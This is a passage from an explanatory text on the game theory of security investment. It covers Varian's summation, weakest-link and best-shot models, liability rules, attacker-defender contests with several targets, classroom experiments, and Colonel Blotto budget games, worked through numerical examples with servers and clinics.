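Suppose the smaller company provides its 2.3 units and the larger one does nothing. Under summation, the larger company would add 0.7 units to reach its preferred total, because this costs 0.7 and raises its expected benefit from 18 to 19. Under best-shot, the two efforts don't add up, so the larger company would have to provide all 3.0 units itself to raise reliability from 90% to 95%, and its payoff would fall from 18 to 16. It prefers to do nothing, so the smaller company working alone is an equilibrium too.

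| Rule | Who works in equilibrium | Reliability in equilibrium | Best reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The larger company | 95% | 96.7% |
| Weakest-link (highest equilibrium) | Both | 90% | 93.3% |
| Best-shot | Either company alone | 90% or 95% | 96.7% |

The 90% equilibrium exists as long as the server is worth a little more than 5 to the smaller company. If it is worth less, the smaller company's effort is so low that the larger one would rather do the job itself. Varian's claim is therefore right when the agents' benefit-cost ratios are far apart, but when the ratios are similar, it describes only one of the possible outcomes.

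Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, found the same thing in contests between groups. In their model, several groups compete for a prize that benefits every member of the winning group, and only the highest effort in each group counts. In equilibrium, at most one member of each group makes any effort. There is always an equilibrium in which the member who values the prize most does the work, as Varian would predict. There may also be "perverse" equilibria in which a member with less to gain does it, if the difference in values is not too large. They contrast this with contests in which efforts add up, where only the member with the highest value works.

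*Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) reaches a third conclusion, that no equilibrium with protection exists under best-shot. Its identical players can protect a shared system or limit their own losses, for instance by keeping backups. As soon as one player protects the system, the others stop, and when nobody does, everyone wants to start again. But this cycle requires all the players to adjust at once. If one player protects the system fully and the rest do nothing, nobody gains by changing, as long as protection costs less than both the backups and the expected loss. The players' main difficulty is agreeing on who will protect the system.

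### Who moves first

If one company chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first can commit to doing nothing. Suppose the smaller company moves first under summation. It contributes nothing, the larger one provides 3.0 units, and reliability is 95%, as before. If the larger company moves first, it receives a payoff of 16 by providing 3.0 units, or 18 by doing nothing and leaving the smaller company to provide 2.3. It therefore does nothing, and reliability falls to 90%.

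When both choose at the same time, the larger company can't free ride like this, because it would want to add the missing 0.7 units itself. If it moves first, it can't add them later. Varian concludes that taking turns never makes a summation system more reliable and may make it less so, and that moving first is always an advantage. If agents do take turns, the system is most reliable when the one with the lower benefit-cost ratio goes first. For example, if a hospital and a supplier both look after a patient database and the supplier has less to lose per unit of cost, the supplier should announce its contribution first.

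Varian considers best-shot the same as summation here, and in the example both have the same outcome. The company that moves first leaves the work to the other. Under weakest-link, moving one after the other helps, as it did on the island, and each company reaches 2.3 units.

### More people, different costs

Varian shows that when agents value the system equally but have different costs of effort, adding agents makes a summation system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. Under summation, the agent with the lowest cost does the work, and the lowest cost is likely to be lower in a larger group. Under weakest-link, the agent with the highest cost determines the system's reliability, and the highest cost is likely to be higher in a larger group.

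To see how large the effect is, suppose each company values the server at 20 and has a cost per unit between 0.5 and 2, with every value in that range equally likely. The table gives the average reliability.

| Companies | Summation: voluntary | Summation: best | Weakest-link: highest equilibrium | Weakest-link: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 97.5% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
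| 10 | 96.8% | 99.7% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 99.97% | 90.1% | 93.8% |

Most of the change comes with the first ten companies. Voluntary reliability can't rise above 97.5% under summation or fall below 90% under weakest-link, because no company has a cost below 0.5 or above 2. The best level under weakest-link depends on the average cost, which doesn't change systematically as the group grows.

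If all the agents are identical, their number does not affect voluntary effort under either rule. Under summation, the best total rises with the number of agents, so larger groups fall further short of it. Under weakest-link, the highest equilibrium remains the best outcome, as in the island example. In this model, a larger weakest-link group does worse only because it is more likely to include someone with unusually high costs or little to gain.

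The favorable result for summation also depends on the amount of work staying the same as members join. Grossklags and colleagues let protection depend on the average effort instead of the total, which is reasonable if every new member brings another machine to look after. Each member then gets only a small share of the benefit of its own effort. If the server example used the average, two companies, each with a value of 20 and a cost of 1, would achieve 90% reliability. Ten such companies would achieve 50%, and twenty would make no effort at all.

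A group may also care how evenly its members share the work. Users of a cryptocurrency, for example, may not want one participant to run most of the network. Azouvi and Hicks model this preference by replacing total effort with total effort divided by the largest contribution. Contributions of 2, 5 and 8 then count as 1.9, while three equal contributions count as 3. In equilibrium, the members who contribute give either the same amount or one of two amounts, and those with low benefit-cost ratios may still free ride. Because this measure rewards only equality, doubling everyone's effort doesn't raise it, and the best outcome is for everyone to contribute the smallest amount possible. Azouvi and Hicks say that finding a measure that also rewards greater total effort is an open problem.

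### Programmers, testers and architects

In *Information Security Economics*, Anderson and Moore apply the results on group size to hiring at software companies. As mentioned earlier, programming is a weakest-link task and testing is a summation task. Anderson and Moore add a best-shot case, in which security depends on one person, such as a security architect. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. They acknowledge that a programmer's competence can be hard to measure.

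Varian's model only partly supports the sensible advice to hire more testers. His agents choose their own effort and benefit from the system's reliability, and under summation all but one of them free ride. If testers behaved this way, hiring more of them would help only by raising the chance of getting one with an especially high benefit-cost ratio, and it wouldn't help at all if the testers were identical. Hiring more does help if the company can make each tester work, because their hours then add up, but this argument is simpler than Varian's.

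The model is more useful for deciding which programmers to hire than how many. In the highest equilibrium, ten equally careful programmers are as good as two. The case for a small team is stronger if each programmer may independently introduce a serious flaw, since every extra programmer then adds another chance of failure. But with fewer programmers, each has to write more code, and the model doesn't account for the mistakes people make when they are tired or hurried.

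### Fines, liability and due care

Because agents ignore each other's losses, Varian considers legal remedies. Under summation, he proposes fining the agent who can reduce the chance of failure most cheaply, by the amount that the others lose. In the example both companies have the same cost, so either could be chosen. Suppose the smaller company has to pay 20 whenever the server fails. Its expected payoff is then

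v₁P − v₂(1 − P) − c₁x₁

Varian's workshop paper has a plus sign before the second term, but this must be a mistake, because his next equation, (v₁ + v₂)P′ = c₁, follows only if the sign is minus. The smaller company now stands to lose 30 from a failure, 10 in its own losses and 20 in fines. It provides 3.4 units, and reliability reaches the best level, 96.7%.

A court could instead order the smaller company to pay the 20 to the larger one. This is strict liability, which applies no matter how careful the smaller company was. The larger company then receives 20 whether or not the server works, so it makes no effort. This is harmless under summation, since the smaller company is supposed to do everything. But Varian warns that excessive payments could tempt people to seek injury, and that each failure would probably attract many plaintiffs asking for as much as they could get. Legal scholars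 call the party who can prevent harm most cheaply the "least-cost avoider". Varian cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell, who points out that this party should bear all the liability only in rather special circumstances, and summation is one of them.

Under weakest-link, strict liability fails because both companies have to make an effort. A company that expects full compensation would do nothing, so the overall level of effort would be zero. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which the court sets a standard of due care. When the system fails, a company has to pay for the other's losses only if it fell short of that standard.

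In the example, the court would set the standard at 2.7 units, the best level for the pair. If the larger company meets it, the smaller one has good reason to meet it too. Below 2.7 units, the smaller company is liable for the full loss of 30, so another unit of effort is worth at least 2 and costs 1. Above 2.7, extra effort is useless because the larger company's 2.7 is then the minimum. Without the rule, the smaller company would stop at 2.3.

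Varian notes that many other equilibria remain and that the standard helps by giving people an obvious level to choose. In this example, though, the only equilibrium left is 2.7 units each. If the larger company falls short, the smaller one can meet the standard and collect full compensation for any failure. It is then certain to get 10, or 7.3 after costs of 2.7, whereas falling short as well would give it at most 6.7. If the smaller company falls short, the larger one gets 17.3 by meeting the standard and at most 16.7 by also falling short. Neither will therefore settle for a low level. This assumes that the careless company can afford to pay and that the court can tell how careful each one was.

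These assumptions are demanding. Naghizadeh and Liu object that liability rules are costly because the cause of a loss is hard to determine. To set the right standard, a court would also need to know each company's costs and benefits, which Naghizadeh and Liu treat as private information. They propose a scheme in which every user suggests effort levels and prices for the whole group. A regulator averages the suggested efforts and uses the prices to calculate taxes and subsidies. In every equilibrium, effort is at its best level and the taxes and subsidies balance.

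People may prefer to stay out of a tax scheme. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) proves that no such scheme can guarantee the best level of effort, voluntary participation and a budget without a deficit all at once in every security game. For example, if ten companies each value the server at 20, the best total effort under summation is 5.3 units, or 0.53 each if they share it equally. A company that leaves saves 0.53 and loses only about 0.01 from lower reliability, because the other nine still provide 5.2 units for their own benefit. Each company would therefore have to receive about 0.52 to stay in, which leaves no company to fund the payments.

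Naghizadeh and Liu also give a weakest-link example, but it applies only to fairly large groups. They replace the minimum with a smooth formula that follows it more closely as a parameter k increases, and show that every scheme fails in groups of more than 2(e/2)^k members. This limit rises as the formula approaches the true minimum, from 43 members when k is 10 to 925 when k is 20. In groups below this limit, they show that one known tax scheme meets all three requirements.

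### Adding an attacker

At the end of his paper, Varian briefly considers an opponent who wants the system to fail. The defender makes effort x at a cost of c per unit, and the attacker makes effort y at a cost of d per unit. Each has a maximum level of effort. The system works with probability P(x − y), so the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts. The defender gains v if the system works, and the attacker gains w if it fails:

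- defender: vP(x − y) − cx
- attacker: w[1 − P(x − y)] − dy

Varian sets the slope of each side's payoff to zero and concludes that the result depends on which side has the lower ratio of cost to benefit. If it is the defender, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter an attack. If it is the attacker, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker makes just enough effort to keep the defender at that maximum.

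The method doesn't work for the attacker because the model assumes that P is concave, meaning that each further unit of net effort helps the defender less than the one before. An attack reduces net effort, and the curve is steeper at lower levels, so each further unit of attack does more damage than the last. The point where the slope of the attacker's payoff is zero is therefore the attacker's worst choice.

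Suppose the larger company defends the server with 3.0 units, and the attacker gains 10 if the server fails and pays 1 per unit of effort. If the attacker does nothing, its expected payoff is 0.5, because the server fails 5% of the time even without an attack. The payoff falls to 0.3 at 0.7 units, where the slope of the payoff is zero, then rises to 1.7 at 2 units and 7.0 at 3.0 units, which cancel out the defence completely. The attacker therefore does best with 3.0 units, whereas according to Varian it should give up because the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit.

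More generally, the attacker's best reply is either no attack or the strongest useful one, which is the smaller of the attacker's maximum effort and the effort that makes failure certain. Varian's first conclusion still holds if the attacker is weak enough. In the example, an attacker who can't manage more than about 1.26 units of effort does better not to attack. His second conclusion fails because it has the attacker choosing the effort with the lowest payoff.

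If both sides have plenty of resources, the example has no equilibrium in which they make fixed choices. A defence of 3.0 units would prompt an attack of the same size. A defender who expected that attack would either add more or give up, and either way the attacker would want to change too, so the two sides would have to randomize. The lottery rule avoids the problem with the slopes because under it both sides gain less from each additional unit.

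In his unfinished 2002 draft, Varian says he will extend the model to teams of attackers and defenders, but the draft ends after the case of one attacker and one defender. His results on group size suggest the conjecture that large teams have an advantage when their members' efforts add up, and small teams have one when the outcome depends on the weakest member. The draft contains no proof of this, and a proof would have to account for the attacker's increasing returns.

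An attacker may also choose to attack only the least protected members. Grossklags and colleagues call this the "weakest-target" game. Only those at the lowest level of protection suffer, as when a spammer takes over whichever computers are easiest to hijack, whereas under the weakest-link rule a breach at that level harms everyone. Each player therefore wants to be slightly better protected than the least protected one. If the attack on that player always succeeds, there is no equilibrium in fixed choices, and with random choices the players make more effort than is good for the group. The group's total cost is lowest when one machine is left unprotected as a decoy and the others get only slightly more protection.

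## When one breach is enough: attacking and defending a weakest-link system

Varian's sketch of an attack had one system and a single level of effort on each side. Clark and Konrad give the defender several targets, all of which must hold, and use the lottery rule. Kovenock and Roberson solve the same kind of game under the auction rule. Extra targets hurt the defender in both versions, but the attacker's best plan is to attack every target under the lottery rule and at most one under the auction rule.

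The attacker receives vA if at least one of n targets falls, and the defender receives vD if all of them hold. Both decide at the same time how much to spend on each target, and neither gets any of the money back. Their expected payoffs are

- defender: vD × (chance that every target holds) − total spending on defence
- attacker: vA × (chance that at least one target falls) − total spending on attack

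Suppose a company has four servers on an open network, so that an intruder who breaks into one can reach the rest. Keeping the intruder out is worth 200 to the company, and getting in is worth 40 to the intruder.

### Under the lottery rule, attack everything

In equilibrium, each side spends the same amount on every server. If the company spends d on each and the intruder spends a, a server holds with probability p = d/(a + d), and the whole system holds with probability pⁿ. One more unit of defence on a single server raises that probability by pⁿ(1 − p)/d, and one more unit of attack lowers it by pⁿ(1 − p)/a. Each side stops when another unit brings in exactly what it costs, so

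- d = pⁿ(1 − p)vD
- a = pⁿ(1 − p)vA

Dividing one equation by the other shows that the two sides spend in proportion to what they stand to gain. Each server therefore holds with probability vD/(vA + vD), which is 5/6 in the example. The company spends 16.1 on each server and the intruder spends 3.2. The chance that all four hold is (5/6)⁴, or 48%, so the company loses slightly more than half the time even though it spends five times as much as the intruder.

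The intruder attacks all four servers, although one breach is enough, because under the lottery rule the first units spent on a server raise the chance of a breach the most. The intruder spends 12.9 in total and gets in 52% of the time, compared with 44% if the same amount went to a single server. The best possible attack on one server would earn the intruder 5.4, compared with 7.8 for attacking all four. This reasoning relies on Clark and Konrad's assumption that luck at one target is independent of luck at the others, so that four small attempts are four separate chances.

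The company's payoff is pⁿ × vD × [1 − n(1 − p)], which is positive only if vD is greater than (n − 1)vA. In the example, the company expects to gain 32 with four servers, 13 with five and nothing with six. Clark and Konrad found that with enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if the defender has an advantage at each one. If every unit of defence counted double, for instance, the company's payoff would reach zero at eleven servers instead of six.

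Now suppose getting in is worth 80 to the intruder. Then (n − 1)vA is 240, which is more than the company's 200. If both sides followed the formulas above, the company would lose 7.4 on average, so it would do better to spend nothing. But it can't always spend nothing, because an intruder who expected no resistance would spend very little, and then a cheap defence would be worthwhile.

The company therefore randomizes between defending all four servers and abandoning all four. It does so only if its expected net gain from defending is zero, which requires n(1 − p) = 1. Each defended server must then hold with probability ¾, which happens when the company spends 15.8 on each server and the intruder spends 5.3. The company defends with probability vD/[(n − 1)vA], or 5/6, so the system survives with probability 5/6 × (¾)⁴, or 26%. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018) proved in *The attack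 and defense of weakest-link networks* that the lottery game has no other equilibrium, whatever the two sides' values.

Surrender makes sense only because the company keeps the money it doesn't spend. A defender with a fixed budget, as in Paarporn and Marden's model, gains nothing by leaving money unspent.

### Under the auction rule, attack one target at most

Both sides have to randomize their spending under the auction rule, because an opponent could exploit any fixed amounts. If the company always spent 20 on each server, for instance, an intruder could spend 21 on one of them and be sure of getting in.

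In Kovenock and Roberson's equilibrium, the company spends a random amount on each server, with every value from 0 to 40 equally likely. An intruder who spends x on one server gets in with probability x/40. Since success is worth 40, the expected gain is x, which is what the attack costs. The intruder breaks even at any amount up to 40 and has no reason to spend more.

The intruder stays away a fifth of the time. Otherwise the intruder picks one server at random and spends a random amount from 0 to 40 on it, so each server has a 20% chance of being attacked. One more unit of defence on a server costs the company 1 and stops another fortieth of those attacks. This lowers the chance of a breach by half a percentage point, which is worth 1 to the company. An attack succeeds half the time because both sides draw their spending from the same range. The system therefore has a 60% chance of surviving,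 and the company's payoff is 40.

The company's spending also has to discourage attacks on two servers at once. Suppose it draws one random amount and spends that amount on each of the four servers. An intruder who spends 30 on one server and 20 on another wins the second only if the company's amount is below 20, and then the first attack has succeeded too. The second attack therefore costs 20 without improving the intruder's chances.

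Kovenock and Roberson point out that the company could instead draw a separate amount for each server. The attack with 20 would then sometimes succeed where the one with 30 fails, raising the intruder's chance of getting in from 75% to 87.5%. That increase is worth 5, but the attack still costs 20, so a second attack is a bad investment whether the amounts are common or separate.

The link between servers matters more when the company is weaker. When vA is 80, the company abandons all four servers 37.5% of the time and otherwise spends a random amount from 0 to 50 on each. It never spends more than 50 on a server because spending 50 on all four would use up the whole 200. The intruder now attacks every time, again choosing one server at random, and spends up to 50. The system survives 31% of the time.

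If the company abandons any server, it has to abandon all four. If it decided separately for each one, with the same 37.5% chance of leaving it undefended, an intruder could put a tiny amount of effort into attacking all four and find at least one undefended 85% of the time. When the company defends either all or none, the same attack works only 37.5% of the time. In every equilibrium under the auction rule, the defender covers all the targets or none of them.

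The table shows how the company fares with different numbers of servers when getting in is worth 40.

| Servers | Lottery rule: chance of survival | Lottery rule: company's payoff | Auction rule: chance of survival | Auction rule: company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 139 | 90% | 160 |
| 2 | 69% | 93 | 80% | 120 |
| 4 | 48% | 32 | 60% | 40 |
| 6 | 33% | 0 | 42% | 0 |
| 10 | 19% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
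| 50 | 4% | 0 | 5% | 0 |

Under the auction rule, the company's payoff is vD − n × vA until it reaches zero, so each extra server lowers that payoff by vA, the value of success to the intruder. The formula uses the full number of targets because each one is indispensable, as does Kovenock and Roberson's exposure index.

Which contest rule is more realistic depends on how much luck is involved. Phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails and hopes that someone clicks, is closer to the lottery rule. A first message to one employee probably adds more to the chance of success than a tenth message to another, so the attacker does better by spreading messages across employees. Guessing an encryption key is closer to the auction rule if the attacker needs a certain amount of computing power and half that amount achieves very little. Kovenock and Roberson regard the auction rule as a useful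 benchmark whenever m in the earlier contest formula is above 2, because both sides' payoffs in a contest over a single target are then the same as under the auction rule.

### What students did with four targets

Kovenock and colleagues tested both equilibria on 96 students at Purdue University. Each game had four targets. Success was worth 200 tokens to the defender, while for the attacker it was worth 40 in half the rounds and 80 in the other half. Each student played 40 rounds under one of the two contest rules, playing both roles and facing a randomly chosen opponent in each round. Students could spend up to the amount success was worth to them, and they lost whatever they spent.

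| Contest rule and attacker's value | System survived: predicted | System survived: observed | Attacker hit at most one target | Attacker hit all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 48% | 49% | 54% | 24% |
| Lottery, 80 | 26% | 32% | 51% | 32% |
| Auction, 40 | 60% | 67% | 89% | 6% |
| Auction, 80 | 31% | 32% | 81% | 12% |

The survival rates are fairly close to the predictions. Under the auction rule, most attackers also behaved as predicted and attacked one target or none. Under the lottery rule, they were predicted to attack all four targets every time, but more than half the time they again attacked one or none.

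Defenders came closer to the theory. When the attacker's value was 40, they covered all four targets in 92% of lottery rounds and 87% of auction rounds, compared with a prediction of 100% for both. When the value was 80, they covered all four in 84% of lottery rounds and none in 12%, compared with predictions of 83% and 17%. In auction rounds at that value, they covered all four 62% of the time and none 30% of the time, compared with predictions of 62.5% and 37.5%. But defenders in the lottery games did not choose the fixed amounts that the equilibrium requires, and their spending on a target ranged from 0 to 50.

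Both sides usually spent more than predicted. Average spending was 21% to 47% above the prediction under the lottery rule and 1% to 22% above it under the auction rule. Defenders facing a high-value attacker under the lottery rule lost an average of 14 tokens per round, although they could have broken even by spending nothing. Overspending is common in contest experiments. Kovenock and colleagues list several explanations from earlier work, including mistakes, impulsiveness and the pleasure of winning.

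They attribute the attacks on single targets to a natural tendency to concentrate on the number of targets needed, which here is one. This tendency would produce the right behaviour under the auction rule even in students who never thought about the defender's random spending, which weakens the evidence for the auction equilibrium. The results are better evidence of how people attack than of whether they understand the difference between the two rules.

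The mistake under the lottery rule also cost attackers little. Kovenock and colleagues matched the attacks against randomly chosen defences from the same games, leaving out attackers who had spent more than twice the predicted amount. With a value of 40, attacks on one target earned 3.8 tokens on average and attacks on all four earned 6.7. Only four of the 40 rounds counted for payment, and the difference was worth about 11 cents in each of those. When they included the heavy spenders, the averages were 2.8 and 3.1. Attackers with more at stake might learn to spread their efforts.

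Baba (2012), in *A Note on a Comparison of Simultaneous and Sequential Colonel Blotto Games*, found the same behavior less often in a separate experiment on Clark and Konrad's game. Attackers concentrated on one target 30% of the time, and both sides again overspent.

Kovenock and colleagues suggest that their results may help explain why periods of intense terrorism are fairly rare. A strong enough defence can make it sensible to attack rarely and in only one place, even when the attacker has money left. A common explanation is that terrorists lack the resources to attack all their targets all the time, but the low-value attackers in the auction games could afford to attack in every round and still stayed out of 28% of them. The experiment shows that strong defence is a possible explanation, but not how much of the pattern in real terrorism is due to it.

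### Teams on both sides

The company in the example controls all four servers, but if several people defend a system together, they may free ride, and so may the members of an attacking team. Chowdhury and Topolyan model a single contest between two such teams under the lottery rule. As in their cartel example, only the attackers' largest effort and the defenders' smallest effort count.

Suppose three hackers face five administrators, and winning is worth 40 to each person on the winning side. In equilibrium, only one hacker makes any effort. All the administrators make the same effort, but many levels are possible. If each administrator spends 10, the active hacker also spends 10 and the system is safe half the time. If each administrator spends 2.5, the hacker spends 7.5 and the system is safe a quarter of the time.

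The administrators are better off at 10, with an expected payoff of 10 each instead of 7.5. Chowdhury and Topolyan single out this outcome because it is "coalition-proof", meaning that no group of teammates could gain by changing their efforts together. Teammates who can talk to each other may well reach it, but weakest-link groups in the experiments described earlier often settled for low contributions.

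As in Varian's weakest-link case, adding equally motivated defenders doesn't change the best equilibrium, but adding a less motivated one does. If winning is worth only 10 to one administrator, that person won't raise their effort above 1.6, and the system is safe only 20% of the time.

Free riding among the attackers can help the defenders. Suppose success is worth 40 to one hacker and 20 to another. In the best equilibrium for the defenders, only the hacker with less to gain attacks, and the system is safe two thirds of the time. The hacker with more to gain stays out because he expects 13.3 from letting the other attack and at most 11.2 from attacking as well. If the attackers' efforts add up, the hacker with more to gain attacks instead, and the system is safe half the time.

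Chowdhury and Topolyan's model and the auction game with four servers both produce a single attack, but for different reasons. In the first, the other hackers hold back because one is already attacking. In the auction game, a single intruder pays for every attack, and a second attack isn't worth the money.

The contest rule also matters when each side is a team. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *Best-shot versus weakest-link in political lobbying*, study teams under the auction rule and find two types of equilibrium in which teammates all follow the same random plan. In the first, each member of the best-shot team has a positive chance of spending the maximum, and each member of the weakest-link team has a positive chance of spending the minimum. In the second, each best-shot player has a positive chance of spending the minimum and a positive chance of spending the maximum, while weakest-link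 players have no positive chance of spending any particular amount. Several members of the best-shot team may therefore spend money at once, although only the largest effort counts.

### One attack after another

An intruder who attacks four servers at once may waste effort on three of them, since one breach is enough. Attacking one server at a time and continuing only after a failure would take less effort. Baba lets the attacker choose the timing, shows that the attacker prefers to strike in sequence, and concludes that Clark and Konrad's simultaneous game would never arise. That conclusion seems too strong when the first attempt warns the defender or there isn't time for a second, since the attacker may then have to try everything at once.

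*Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) analyses sequential attacks under the auction rule in a "game of siege". The defender must win every battle, and both sides see the result of each before spending on the next. The game is solved by working backwards from the last battle.

Suppose holding out is worth 150 to the defender and victory is worth 50 to the attacker. A defender who reaches the last battle can expect a payoff of 100 from it, the difference between the two values. That 100 is then the prize for winning the battle before, which has an expected payoff of 50. With three battles to go, the defender still fights for that prize of 50, but the expected payoff is zero. With four battles to go, winning the first one brings no prize, so the defender gives up at once. In general, the defender fights only if vD is greater than (n − 1)vA, the same threshold as in Clark and Konrad's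 model.

With three battles, the defender wins them with probabilities ½, ¾ and 5/6, in that order, so the system survives 31% of the time. If the attacker had to attack all three targets at once, the system would survive half the time. Attacking in sequence can also greatly increase the attacker's profit. In the example with four servers, an intruder who values success at 80 earns 30 under the auction rule when the attacks are simultaneous, but nearly the full 80 when they are sequential, because the company surrenders at the start.

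Real defenders may persist more than the theory predicts. Deck and Sheremeta tested the game on 96 students at Chapman University, again with an attacker's value of 50. Defenders with a value of 150 survived three battles 41% of the time, compared with the predicted 31%. Those with a value of 100 were predicted to give up at once, but they survived 29% of the time. Both sides also spent more as the end approached, although in equilibrium attacks weaken with each battle the defender wins. Defenders may fight on against poor odds because of the same eagerness to win that leads people to overspend in other contests. They may also find it hard to reason backwards through several battles.

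### When the defender doesn't know the weakest link

In all these models, the defender knows how well each part of the system can resist an attack. Companies often know much less. They can get a price for a firewall, but they can only guess how hard it would be for an attacker to get around it. Böhme and Moore (2010) analyse this problem in their model of the "iterated weakest link".

The defender faces a number of possible attacks and can pay to block each one. The defender ranks them by expected cost to the attacker, but the true costs may be higher or lower. In every round, the defender decides whether to add defences. The attacker knows the true costs and carries out the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The defender therefore learns from each attack which gap to close next.

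Böhme and Moore give the example of payment-card fraud in Britain. When banks introduced cards with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected. But criminals switched more quickly than the banks had foreseen to using cash machines abroad, which lacked the new protections, and to making purchases without the card present. Many banks then began to issue devices that checked PINs for online payments.

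In their numerical example, the asset is worth $1 million, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000 and there are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest has an expected cost of $15,000, and each of the others is expected to cost $1,000 more than the one before. In the table, σ measures how much the true costs tend to differ from the expected costs. A defender with one chance must choose all defences at the start, while one with repeated chances can add more after an attack.

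| Uncertainty (σ) | One chance: defences chosen | One chance: rounds with an attack | Repeated chances: defences at the start | Repeated chances: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

With no uncertainty, the defender blocks the eleven attacks that cost up to $25,000. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the twelfth would cost more than it gains. With a little uncertainty, a defender who can invest only once adds an extra defence for safety. With a lot of uncertainty, money spent in advance is so likely to go to the wrong defences that this defender protects nothing. Clark and Konrad's defenders know exactly what they are facing, but they sometimes give up too because defence is too expensive.

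A defender who can decide repeatedly does better by starting with fewer defences and waiting to see where the attacks come. At σ = 1, this defender suffers more attacks than one who must decide everything in advance, but earns a return of 53% on security spending instead of 31%. Böhme and Moore conclude that it can be rational to leave some known gaps open until somebody uses them, so a breach is not always a sign of incompetence. They add that when uncertainty is moderate and defences have large upfront costs, it is worth protecting more from the start.

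This is a reasonable argument for losses like card fraud, which a bank can absorb and learn from. In the example, an attack destroys only 2.5% of the asset's value. The argument doesn't apply to a system that a single breach would ruin, because its defender gets no later round in which to use the lesson. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses. If a company's breach harms its customers or other firms, waiting may be profitable for the company but bad for others. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that this may call for public policy.

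A defender can also try to reduce the uncertainty before any attack. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest-link model with an earlier stage in which a software maker can pay for more secure engineering. By doing so, the maker learns more about the program's flaws and makes the remaining ones more expensive to exploit, so it relies less on learning from breaches after release.

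## When damage adds up: the same budgets under all three rules

In the weakest-link games, the company lost everything after one breach, but many attacks do less damage. If ten clinics each keep a tenth of the patient records, a thief who breaks into one clinic gets only that tenth, and the losses from several break-ins add up. The best-known models of this case give each side a budget that has no other use, so we can compare how the same two budgets perform under all three rules.

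### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

Émile Borel introduced the Colonel Blotto game in 1921. Two players each divide a fixed budget over several targets without seeing the other's choice. The auction rule decides who wins each target, and each player tries to win as much total value as possible. Borel solved the game for equal budgets and three equal targets. Brian Roberson solved it for unequal budgets and any number of equal targets in 2006. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) gives the first efficient method of approximating an equilibrium for any two budgets and any target values, as long as both players assign the same values to the targets.

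The game is hard because a unit spent at one target can't be spent at another, so a player can't choose a random amount for each target separately. The General Lotto game avoids this difficulty by requiring players to stay within budget only on average. A player with a budget of 100 may spend 150 on one occasion and 50 on another.

Suppose the ten clinics are equally valuable, the attacker has a budget of 100 and the defender has 40. In the General Lotto equilibrium, the attacker spends a random amount on each clinic, with every value from 0 to 20 equally likely. The defender leaves each clinic unprotected 60% of the time and otherwise spends a random amount chosen the same way. A protected clinic withstands the attack half the time, so the defender keeps 20% of the records on average.

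Neither side can do better by changing its plan alone. Each unit of defence adds 5 percentage points to the chance of holding the clinic that receives it, so 40 units save two clinics on average however the defender divides them. The attacker can take the six unprotected clinics with tiny amounts. Each further unit of attack adds 2 percentage points to the chance of taking a clinic, so 100 units take two more on average.

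In general, if the defender has X and the attacker has Y, the defender keeps this share of the total value:

- X/(2Y) if X is less than Y
- 1 − Y/(2X) otherwise

The number of targets makes no difference, and neither does the way the value is divided among them. If one clinic has twice as many records as another, both sides spend twice as much on it on average.

This assumes that the attacker can't see how the defender has allocated its budget. Paarporn and Marden also consider defences set up in advance and visible to the attacker. The defender's best plan is again to spend in proportion to value, but the attacker can then match the defence at as many targets as its budget allows. If the defender commits its whole budget this way, it keeps only 1 − Y/X of the value, which is nothing when the budgets are equal. Keeping 90% takes ten times the attacker's budget, compared with five times when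 the defender can randomize in secret.

### What average budgets leave out

In the example, both sides could achieve the same result without exceeding their budgets. The attacker can group the clinics into five pairs and split 20 units at random between the two clinics in each pair. Every clinic still receives a random amount from 0 to 20, but the total is always 100. The defender can pick four clinics at random, form two pairs and do the same, which always uses 40 units. The average result depends only on the odds at each clinic, so the defender still keeps 20%.

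Under the exact condition that Bichler and Ghosh use, this is possible if and only if no target's share of the total value exceeds half the ratio of the smaller budget to the larger. With ten equally valuable targets, each is worth a tenth of the total, so the smaller budget must be at least a fifth of the larger.

Below that limit, fixed budgets are worse for the poorer side. Kovenock and Roberson point out in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (2010) that a player with more than n times the opponent's budget can spend more than the opponent's whole budget at every target and win everything. With ten targets and a budget ratio just above ten, the General Lotto formula would still give the poorer side almost 5%. Paarporn and Marden consider General Lotto an accurate approximation for about ten targets or more.

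Both versions are simplest when the two sides agree on what each target is worth. One side's gain is then the other's loss, and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. If a clinic's records matter more to its patients than to a thief, one side's gain may not equal the other's loss, and different equilibria can have different payoffs. Kovenock and Roberson find many such cases in a separate paper on the two games.

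### Ten targets and equal budgets

For a weakest-link system with average budgets, Paarporn and Marden give the same formula with the attacker's budget multiplied by n. The probability that every target holds is

- X/(2nY) if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY/(2X) otherwise

As in the auction game with four servers, the defender covers all n targets and the attacker strikes only one. The defender therefore needs n units of budget for each unit of protection, which has the same effect as facing an attacker with n times the budget.

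Swapping the roles gives the result for a best-shot system, with the defender's budget now multiplied by n. The probability that at least one target holds is nX/(2Y) if nX is less than Y, and 1 − Y/(2nX) otherwise. The table applies the three formulas to ten targets.

| Rule | Result with equal budgets | Defender's budget for a 90% result |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 5% chance that all ten hold | 50 times the attacker's |
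| Summation | 50% of the value kept | 5 times the attacker's |
| Best-shot | 95% chance that at least one holds | Half the attacker's |

With a hundred targets, the weakest-link defender would need 500 times the attacker's budget, and the best-shot defender would need a twentieth of it. The summation defender would still need five times the attacker's budget.

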